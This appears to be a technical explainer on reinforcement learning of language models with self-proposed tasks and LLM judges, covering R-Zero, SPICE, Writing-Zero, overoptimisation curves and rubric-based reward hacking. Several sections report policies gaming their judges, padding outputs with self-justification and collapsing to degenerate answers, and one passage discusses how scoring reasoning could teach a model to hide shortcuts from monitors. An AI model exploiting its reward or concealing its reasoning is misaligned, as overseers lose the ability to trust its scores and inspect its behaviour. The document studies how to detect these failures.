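If the hint halves the probability of every token, the reward is 0.69. The researchers subtract a penalty for hints longer than 200 characters and another for repeated tasks. For the lighthouse brief, the hint might be that the radio should stay broken. A draft in which the keeper repairs it would become much less probable, so the proposer would earn a high reward. The researchers then train the policy to prefer answers written with the hint.

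A large change is not necessarily an improvement. For example, the hint "write in French" would make any English draft far less probable. The researchers drop the half of the answer pairs with the largest changes, partly because such pairs make training unstable. This would remove the French stories, along with some of the best hints. The researchers report a gain of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, a general test of open-ended requests. When Chu and colleagues ran the method on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average on their three open-ended benchmarks rose by 1.3 points.

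### Proposing from nothing

A proposer that works without source data needs another way to get correct answers. In *Absolute Zero*, one model both writes and solves coding tasks, and running the code determines the correct answer. This gives a reliable score but limits the tasks to programs.

R-Zero uses two copies of one model and treats the policy's majority answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths average rose from 42.6 to 49.9 after 45 training steps. It reached only 45.0 with an untrained proposer, so the difficulty reward helped. It helped less for an 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 53.7 with a trained proposer and 52.1 with an untrained one.

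These gains did not last. In a longer run, the 4-billion-parameter model's average peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 46.5 by step 60. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at step 15. Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers to samples of R-Zero's questions with GPT-4o's answers and found that the majority was right 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, so the policy's majority vote was less reliable for labeling the correct answers.

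Wrong majority answers can also reinforce themselves. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on existing maths problems with its own majority answers as labels. The model came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its answers agreed, so its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, even as its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. R-Zero's filter would discard questions with unanimous answers, which guards against this extreme case but not against an ordinary wrong majority.

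Voting is even less useful for stories because two good drafts rarely match. Huang and colleagues say their method, R-Zero, is hard to apply to creative writing.

### Proposing from documents

In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and policy. As the proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. It later tries to answer the question as the policy, without the passage. This solves two problems with proposing tasks without source data, because the answer comes from outside the model and the proposer can ask about things the policy doesn't already know.

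Liu and colleagues show that the proposer's questions get harder during training. From a passage on the scale of the solar system, an early version of the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later version generated a question about how far an alien planet must be from its star for its moon to produce a perfect eclipse. An early policy's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% when the questions came from later proposers. The policy also improved with training, and the pass rate on an early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85%.

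The researchers compared SPICE with the two systems that start from nothing, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and eleven benchmarks.

| Method | Source of the tasks | Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | The model alone | Majority vote | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | The model alone | Running code | 40.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | The document | 44.9 |

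The comparison probably overstates the gap with R-Zero. R-Zero's maths average was 45.0 in these tests but 49.9 in its own paper, close to SPICE's 50.6. The two teams ran the benchmarks differently, and even the untrained model's scores differed. Removing only the documents from SPICE is a better test of their effect, and it lowered the average by about three points, from 43.9 to 40.7.

Lu and colleagues use documents in a simpler way. GPT-5 removes several important sentences from a textbook answer, a forum post or a piece of code, then writes plausible but wrong alternatives. The policy has to pick out the original from among these alternatives. The method produced over 700,000 tasks from material that earlier training sets had left out because no program could check it.

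The new tasks helped models that had stopped learning from the old ones. A heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 70% of the new tasks, compared with 25% of an older set. Further training with the new tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 2.3 points across 15 benchmarks, while further training on the old tasks alone lowered it by 0.8.

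The 70% figure needs care because guessing also produces mixed results. With nine options and 16 attempts, a model guessing at random has an 85% chance of getting at least one answer right. A task far beyond the policy's ability would therefore usually count as useful. A stricter filter would require clearly more correct answers than guessing produces, such as five out of 16 instead of one.

Unlike the previous two methods, the research-planning tasks train a model to write something long. Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which include being specific and giving reasons. A plan over 750 words lost a full point, because longer plans tend to score higher on rubrics.

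Twenty-five experts then compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated it 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated. Experts found them more feasible than the original model's plans only 36% of the time, and clearer only 44% of the time. The judge had been poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort. A stronger judge's scores also stopped following the training judge's after about 120 steps, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

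Rubrics with details from the papers helped here too. A 4-billion-parameter policy met 29.7% of rubric items after training with a judge that had a rubric for each goal, and 20.9% when the judge had only the seven guidelines. The test favours the policy trained with rubrics, because it used the same kind of rubric. Training on medical goals also improved plans for machine-learning goals by 15%, as scored by three other language models.

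Training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference plans reduced the share of rubric items it met from 12.0% to 3.4%. A weak reference written from a good paper can evidently still help a judge, since reinforcement learning gave slightly worse results when the reference was removed from the judge's prompt.

Documents supply facts and requirements that the policy lacks, though they supply less for a story. A model can take a situation and details from the keeper's memoir that it would not have invented, but the memoir can't establish which of two drafts is better.

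### Mixing unequal sources

Sources differ greatly in size. Suppose a developer has 900,000 web pages, 90,000 papers and 10,000 conversations. If the developer picks documents at random, 90% of tasks will come from web pages and 1% from conversations. Drawing a third of the tasks from each source would use every conversation many times before the proposer had read most of the web pages. A common compromise is to weight each source by the square root of its size.

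| Source | Documents | Square root | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900,000 | 949 | 70% |
| Papers | 90,000 | 300 | 22% |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 100 | 7% |

A given conversation is now about 9.5 times as likely to be picked as a given web page. In 100,000 draws, the proposer would read about 7,400 conversations, close to the whole collection. In a million draws, it would read each conversation about seven times, so a larger run needs either a smaller share of conversations or a way to get several different tasks from each one.

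Filtering changes these shares. If 10% of the tasks from web pages pass the checks, compared with 40% of those from papers and conversations, the training set will be 37% web pages, 47% papers and 16% conversations. It is therefore safer to set the shares for accepted tasks and draw from each source until it fills its share.

In SPICE, training on general web documents alone gave average scores of 44.4 in maths and 37.0 in general reasoning. Training on maths pages alone gave 53.4 and 29.8, and training on a mixture of the two gave 50.6 and 35.0. Liu and colleagues report that the mixture was best overall, with 44.9 against 43.2 for the maths pages. But the maths pages average 44.8 when all eleven benchmarks are weighted equally, so the mixture's advantage was mainly that it did reasonably well in both areas.

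Large developers combine many more sources. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, with 37 datasets and 21 verifiers (the programs or models that score the outputs), so some verifiers must have served several datasets. A mixture like this needs a set share for each kind of scoring, as well as for each subject, or the tasks with the cheapest verifiers may crowd out the rest. Developers also have to decide how to combine scores from different verifiers, which the next section covers.

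### How proposed tasks go wrong

A proposer that must produce checkable answers will drift towards multiple choice, short facts and lists. Golden Goose uses multiple choice for two reasons. When Lu and colleagues asked for the missing text itself, heavily trained models tended to solve the whole problem again instead of filling the gap, and scoring the replies would have needed a strong judge. But a policy can learn to recognise a story's original ending without learning to write one. The format affects results even on questions with definite answers. In SPICE, using only multiple-choice questions gave averages of 46.9 in maths and 35.7 in general reasoning, while using only free-form questions gave 52.5 and 31.8.

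Recording the type of each task before and after filtering shows whether the filter favors tasks that are easy to grade. It does if, for example, research plans make up 30% of the proposals but only 5% of the accepted tasks. Filters that drop any criterion on which two judges disagree risk the same bias, because judges disagree most about critical analysis.

A proposer's tasks can narrow to a few topics, because once it finds a kind of task that earns a high reward, training pushes it to write more of that kind. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists "curriculum collapse" among the main risks of self-generated tasks. R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero all group the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and deduct the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. If 30 of 100 questions are near copies, each loses 0.30, while a unique question loses 0.01. Without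 this penalty, R-Zero's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

BLEU detects repeated wording but can miss repeated ideas. "A lighthouse keeper mends a radio before a storm" and "An islander fixes the transmitter as a hurricane nears" share almost no word sequences, but they are briefs for the same story. A second check should therefore compare meaning. A model can reduce each brief to its situation and conflict, and code can count how often each combination occurs. For document-based tasks, the developer can also compare the topics of the accepted tasks with those of the source documents.

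**False premises.** The difficulty reward encourages tasks that assume something untrue or are ambiguous. If half the policy's answers to "How many months have 28 days?" are 12 and half are 1, R-Zero's formula gives the question the maximum reward, although the disagreement is about the wording and not the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues point out that R-Zero's filter removes questions on which very few answers agree, many of which are ambiguous. A question with evenly split answers still passes. A variant in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the policy, which could favour the same question.

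To catch these tasks, a model that has the source can list everything the prompt assumes and look for support for each assumption. A research goal to explain why a drug prevents an illness should fail this check if the paper found no effect. A second model can state how it interprets the question, and differing interpretations are a reason to rewrite the prompt. Some tasks with false premises are worth keeping, as long as the rubric rewards the policy for pointing out the problem, as with the impossible tasks described earlier.

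A hidden answer taken from a document can be wrong because the document has errors or because the proposer misread it. For example, some solutions on the maths forum that supplied part of Golden Goose's material are incomplete. When the hidden answer is wrong, training will penalise a policy that gives the right answer, and the task may look usefully hard because the policy so often "fails" it.

Strong models can help find such errors by answering the question without the document. If several agree with one another but not with the hidden answer, the developer should have a person review the task or check the answer against a second source. The models' answer should not automatically replace the hidden one, because they may all have learned the same mistake. For research papers, the developer should also look for corrections and retractions. No such check exists for a plan's untested assumptions,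 because the paper reports only the approach its researchers chose.

**Overlap with test sets.** Web pages, textbooks and forums contain many of the problems that benchmarks use, and a proposer may copy or rephrase one. Training on that problem then raises the policy's test score without any general improvement. Searching for long shared word sequences finds copies, but finding rephrased problems requires comparing meaning and then having a model or a person read the closest matches.

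Developers should divide the documents between training and testing before the proposer reads them. If they divide the finished tasks instead, two tasks from the same document can end up one in training and the other in testing. Testing on documents newer than the model adds further protection. Goel and colleagues drew one of their test sets from papers posted in August and September 2025, after the release of the models they studied, so neither the original training nor the new tasks could have included those papers.

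## Training a model on judge scores

Once a developer has prompts, rubrics and a tested judge, training repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times, so a small flaw in how that step handles scores affects the whole run.

### One step and its cost

Suppose each step uses 256 prompts, and each prompt has a rubric with ten criteria.

1. The policy writes eight drafts for each prompt, 2,048 in all.
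2. Code checks hard requirements such as length.
3. The judge marks each draft on each criterion, which takes 20,480 verdicts.
4. Code combines each draft's verdicts into a score.
5. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the weights.

Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts in a 50-step training run. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight drafts and about 7.4 criteria per prompt, so the run needed roughly 95,000 verdicts. At the same price per verdict, a step with 20,480 verdicts would cost about $2.60, and 1,000 of those steps would cost about $2,600.

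With this many verdicts, some calls to the judge will fail. If one in 1,000 fails, about 20 verdicts are missing from every step. *Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training models to write, gives a draft a reward of 0.4 when scoring fails. If the other seven drafts in the group all score 0.7, the unscored draft gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. If the others all score 0.2, it gets 2.65. It is safer to retry the call and, if it fails again, leave the draft out of the group.

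### Settings

The judge can mark the whole rubric in one call, as in *Writer-R1*, or one criterion per call, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit. Separate calls make it less likely that a strong plot will raise the score for prose, but the judge has to process every draft ten times. If the brief and draft take 500 tokens and each criterion takes 50, separate calls use about 11 million input tokens per step, compared with 2 million for single calls. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of a prompt, so placing the draft before the criterion reduces the extra cost.

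Using a better judge usually improves accuracy more than adding votes from a weak one. On 80 test conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 19.4%. Combining several verdicts from Gemini added at most 1.1 percentage points, and doing the same with GPT-5.4 nano made it slightly less accurate. A majority vote among the three models reached 57.1%, below Gemini alone. They ran each setup only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

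β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, determines how much a scoring error matters. Under the e^(score ÷ β) rule given earlier, overrating a draft by 0.05 makes it 1.6 times as likely when β is 0.1 and 12 times as likely when β is 0.02. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the judge is noisier.

Length can bias the update as well as the score. The original GRPO formula averages the update over the tokens in each draft, so the longer a bad draft is, the smaller the penalty on each token. If the draft has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −1/200 in a 200-token draft but only −1/1,000 in a 1,000-token draft. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token counts equally.

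Developers also have to decide whether the judge sees the reasoning the policy writes before its answer. Reading it could help the judge notice an unsupported conclusion. But if the judge marks down reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the policy may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it, and people who check the reasoning for misbehaviour would lose that evidence.

Developers can fail to keep the reasoning out of the score without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several failures at Anthropic. The company reported that about 8% of the reasoning texts in training its Claude Mythos model had accidentally reached the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Developers can guard against this by removing the reasoning in code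 and inspecting a sample of the prompts the judge received.

### Mixing tasks with different scores

A training batch often contains both maths problems, which code scores as 0 or 1, and stories, which a judge scores. The standard deviation is 0.5 in a maths group with half the answers right, but might be 0.05 in a story group. If GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, each maths answer then has ten times as much influence on the weights as each story. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation removes the imbalance but magnifies noise in groups whose stories are nearly equal. A compromise is to divide by the typical standard deviation for that kind of task, measured over many groups.

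| Group | Standard deviation | Typical push, no division | Divided by the group's own | Divided by the task's typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, half the answers right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Stories that clearly differ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Stories of nearly equal quality | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 |

The mix of tasks can also shift during training. Suppose a batch has 128 maths prompts and 128 story prompts. If 44% of the maths groups are unanimous, the rate Bay and Yearick calculated, only about 72 maths groups contribute to the update, and stories make up 64% of the remaining groups. Drawing extra maths prompts to replace the unanimous groups, as *DAPO* does, restores the balance.

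A judge can also give partial credit on tasks that have a definite goal. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars and customer databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each step in a rubric as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential steps passed. An attempt that completed three of the five essential steps scored 0.6, whereas a check of the final result would have given it zero. After training, the model scored at least 0.75 on 17.3% of benchmark tasks, up from 7.7%.

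Dumitru and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing rewards would have given the model nothing to learn from in most groups. That is plausible, but they report no comparison run with such rewards. They also work at Scale AI, which offers the training tasks to customers.

### A run that improved and then declined

Gains can disappear quickly, as they did in the $12 run by Rao and Callison-Burch. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 80% of 402 prompts with detailed instructions and expert-written criteria, and kept the rest for validation. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth.

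On the 81 validation prompts, the average judge score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The same judge supplied the training reward, so the late decline was probably a breakdown in training rather than the policy fooling the judge.

Some of the usual warning signs did not appear. The divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.003 throughout. Average length fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. The clearest sign was that entropy, which measures the policy's uncertainty about each next token, fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

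Even the gain at step 25 is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that step because it scored highest on the validation prompts, which inflates its score on them. When GPT-5.4 mini graded fresh responses to the same prompts, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and could have been due to chance. Saving the weights every few steps and choosing the best version is sensible, but measuring the gain requires a third set of prompts that wasn't used to make the choice.

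### Writing-Zero

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, report a larger experiment, mostly on Chinese writing tasks. Their judge reads two texts, writes down principles for the comparison, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They trained it in three stages:

1. They reduced 30,000 human comparisons of writing to about 10,000 with a strong winner and a clear gap, according to a conventional reward model.
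2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to imitate the judgments on the 500 or so pairs where Claude agreed with the human choice both times.
3. GRPO then rewarded the Qwen model for scoring the preferred text higher. A lead of two points or more earned the full reward of 1, while a lead of half a point earned 0.25. Scoring the wrong text higher earned −1.

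The rule for training the writer, called bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), picks one of the policy's drafts at random as a reference and compares the others with it:

advantage = 1 if the draft beats the reference in every vote, otherwise −1

GRPO's usual clipped update uses the advantage directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. If B is the reference among the four lighthouse drafts, C and D get 1 and A gets −1. If D is the reference, A, B and C get −1. Averaged over the possible references, D gets 1, C gets 0.33, B gets −0.33 and A gets −1, which matches the order from comparing every pair. A group of 16 needs 15 comparisons per vote, while comparing every pair takes 120.

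A very strong or very weak reference gives nearly every draft the same advantage, so BRPO discards a group if

|sum of advantages| ÷ number of drafts > 0.6

With 16 drafts, a group that splits 12 to 4 is kept, but one that splits 13 to 3 is discarded. If the judge ranks the drafts consistently, this removes roughly two groups in five. The policy still has to generate those unused drafts, which partly offsets the saving in comparisons.

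Jia and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO using a conventional reward model, starting from both an untuned Qwen model and one already trained on examples. They evaluated the results on WritingBench, a public test scored by a language model, and on a private test that uses a reward model they say agrees closely with people.

| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Private test |
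|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Untuned | Reward model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Untuned | Pairwise judge and BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Tuned on examples | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Tuned on examples | Reward model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Tuned on examples | Pairwise judge and BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score, 8.87, had degenerated into producing mostly gibberish, so WritingBench is a poor guide here. On average, 22% of that model's response was redundant self-justification, such as explaining how well the text met the request, compared with under 5% for the untuned model trained with the pairwise judge.

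The pairwise judge was also the less accurate scorer. It picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time on one set of writing comparisons and 54.8% on another, while the reward model's rates were 64.7% and 62.8%. A likely explanation is that accuracy on ordinary texts does not measure how well a scorer handles the strange texts a policy produces during training. The judge's mistakes may also have been more random, and so less harmful over many groups. The experiment changed the scorer and the training rule together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

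The human comparisons support only the narrower claim that BRPO training improved the tuned model. On 166 prompts, evaluators preferred the model after BRPO training 47 times, preferred the earlier version 13 times and called the rest ties. They also preferred the BRPO version to the one trained with the reward model, by 28 to 18, but that gap could easily be chance.

### Pictures compared with a rated pool

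BRPO measures each draft only against the policy's other drafts. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a project that instead compared outputs with a fixed pool. A Qwen model wrote code for watercolours of flowers, a browser rendered the code as pictures, and a judge scored them.

The first reward was a weighted sum of nine signals. It levelled off at about 0.65, with every picture showing the same flat flower with five rounded petals. Five of the signals were judges' ratings of qualities such as technique, depth and fit to the prompt. These ratings had pairwise correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, so they were in effect a single signal with 48% of the weight. A reward for code length carried another 32%, but after about 30 steps every output received it in full, so it had no further effect.

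Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated pictures by hand and built a pool of 581, including 117 favourites. The judge compared each new picture with two from the pool, and the share of comparisons the new picture won made up 60% of the new reward. A separate model of human preferences supplied 30%, and two code checks supplied the remaining 10%. The new run reached 0.65 three times as fast and kept rising, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000.

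A score of 0.65 means something different under each formula, so the two reward curves are not directly comparable. A blind comparison of pictures from both runs would be better evidence. Choosing opponents at random also adds noise, because a weak picture compared with two weak opponents can outscore a good one compared with two favourites. Using the same two opponents for every picture in a group would remove this noise. A fixed pool becomes less useful once the policy's pictures beat most of it, and this one reflects a single person's taste.

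### Models that score themselves

Some developers use the policy as its own judge. During the training of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, the model used written rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts. Moonshot AI kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgment would improve along with the policy. This grounds the judge in facts, but it is less clear that training on checkable tasks teaches a model to judge qualities such as how well a story ends.

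*AudioRSI* (2026) applies self-scoring to a model that reasons about sound recordings. A copy of the policy compares the reasoning in each response with the reasoning in the others:

self-score = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of responses − 1)

The total reward gives equal weight to the model's score for its own reasoning and the reward for the checked final answer. If all eight answers are correct, the checked reward is the same for each and gives GRPO no training signal, but the self-scores still differ. The update then depends entirely on how the model scores its own reasoning, including any blind spots in that scoring. The method also scores the reasoning text directly, which carries the risk to honest reasoning described earlier.

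### Loss of variety

Training on a single score tends to favour one kind of output even when others are nearly as good. Suppose the radio is repaired in half of a policy's lighthouse stories and stays broken in the other half. The judge gives the first kind an average score of 0.72 and the second 0.70. By the exponential formula above, the first kind rises from 50% to 55% of outputs when β is 0.1, and to 88% when β is 0.01. With no penalty, the highest-scoring policy writes only the first kind. The 0.02 gap may reflect only raters' preference for familiar text, which the judge has learned.

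In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' outputs are. They collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity between lists. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Responses by one model to the same prompt averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their responses seemed to fall into just two main groups, rivers and weavers.

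Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. In a new sample of 750 metaphors, 80.5% used a river and the rest used scattered other images.

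Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same prompt vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human metaphors might also cluster around a few ideas. The studies also compare finished models, and Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity remain unclear. The evidence that training on a score narrows a policy comes from other work, such as the identical flowers in the painting project and the falling entropy in Rao and Callison-Burch's run. Those are only two cases, and training had other problems in both.

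### Rewards for variety

The obvious response is to reward the policy for producing varied drafts. Each draft gets a variety score, such as the share of other drafts in its group that tell a different story. Suppose a group contains six stories in which the keeper repairs the radio, one in which the radio stays broken, and one unreadable draft.

| Draft | Quality | Variety | Quality + variety | Quality × variety |
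|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six repair stories | 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Dead-radio story | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Unreadable draft | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

Adding the scores ranks the unreadable draft above a competent story. Multiplying them avoids this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does so, using a trained classifier to decide which responses mean the same thing. But multiplication also fails when nearly all the responses in a group are alike. With seven repair stories and one unreadable draft, each repair story scores 0.11 and the unreadable draft 0.20. Giving credit for variety only to responses that meet a minimum quality would prevent that.

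A policy can also exploit a score for variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many ways each model's responses varied rose by 66%. Yet the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A reward based on the first measure could therefore favor drafts that put the same idea in new words, so it is safer to compare the drafts' central ideas, as with proposed tasks. The result also suggests trying a better prompt first, since that takes almost no effort, although they did not test whether the more varied metaphors were any good.

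Comparing drafts within a group misses repetition across prompts. A policy could write eight different lighthouse stories and eight different war stories but end one story in each group with the same line about silence, and those two stories would still earn full credit for variety. Developers can look for this repetition by collecting the endings, names and images from responses to a few hundred unrelated prompts and counting how often each one recurs.

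## Detecting when the model exploits its judge

A training score can rise because the policy is getting better at the task, or only because it is learning to exploit the judge. To tell which, developers need a second measure that isn't used in training, such as a stronger judge, a test with known answers or a group of readers. The basic sign of exploitation is a training score that keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls.

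### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI plotted this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings cost too much to collect at every point on a curve, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised outputs against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

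Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. If the starting model's gold score is zero, the curves have these forms:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the size of the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n.

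| Drafts | Divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

The small model's own score rises with each row of the table. Most of the real gain comes from the first 16 drafts, and continuing the search to 22,000 drafts loses a quarter of the real gain. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance from the starting model at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at 2.7 times its peak distance. The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

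Later experiments with language-model judges often show the same rise and fall, but the gold score has become harder to trust. In some runs, that score kept rising while the outputs became useless. In others, the judge applied its rubric correctly, but the answers still got worse by other measures.

Exploitation is also not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct, trained so that those probabilities match how often the answers really are correct. The judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. But the tasks had an answer key, and each run covered 25,600 outputs, far fewer than the roughly one million in the medical runs described next. In a longer run, the policy might have found a weakness in the judge.

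### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

Comparing two total scores can reveal a problem without locating it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared judges criterion by criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs but had no influence on training.

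Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the training judge starts to credit criteria with a total weight of 40, and every panel judge rejects criteria that make up 18 of that weight, the rate is 45%. The measure is cautious because a criterion is left out of the rejected weight if even one panel judge accepts it.

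| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, earned higher panel scores than the small policy. Their exploitation rates still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a more capable policy did not eliminate exploitation.

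The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy has found no new trick. Suppose the policy fails 1,000 criteria and the judge wrongly credits a random 10% of them at each check. About 90 of those 100 wrong credits will be new each time. If the policy also learns to meet 90 more criteria, half of the new credits are wrong. If real progress then slows to 30, the wrong share rises to 75%. But such random errors would not widen the gap between the two total scores, and under GPT-4o-mini the gap did widen. A developer should therefore track both the rate and the gap.

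The lower rates under GPT-OSS-120B are also an imprecise measure of that judge's mistakes, because some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been right. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did.

An outside test supports the main result. The researchers ran the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The GPT-4o-mini policy's decline is only 1.5 points and comes from a single training run, but it began at about the time the panel's score peaked, and the training score did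 not show it.

### How the judge goes wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error without mentioning the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. The examples below apply the groups to the lighthouse story.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits a criterion when only part of it holds | 36.0% | "The radio is broken and its failure causes a later event", for a story that only mentions a broken radio |
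| The judge assumes something that the text never states | 34.6% | "The keeper makes a choice that costs him something", for a story that names no cost |
| The judge accepts something merely related | 29.4% | "An early detail prepares the ending", because the opening and the ending both mention the sea |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more text of the kind that the judge already misread, and apparently did not invent a new kind of deception.

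That makes the errors fairly easy to look for. A developer can sample recent credits and ask the judge to quote the words that satisfy each part of the criterion. If there are no such words, the credit is wrong. This catches the first two errors better than the third, because a judge that confuses two related ideas will still quote something, but the words will express the wrong idea.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

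Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. The program then measured how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average over tokens of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with the rubric)

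Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap is log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04. The policy now writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

This works because the policy already writes good answers when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric in its prompt, higher than any trained version scored without it. The gap therefore measures progress towards good answers, and the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training.

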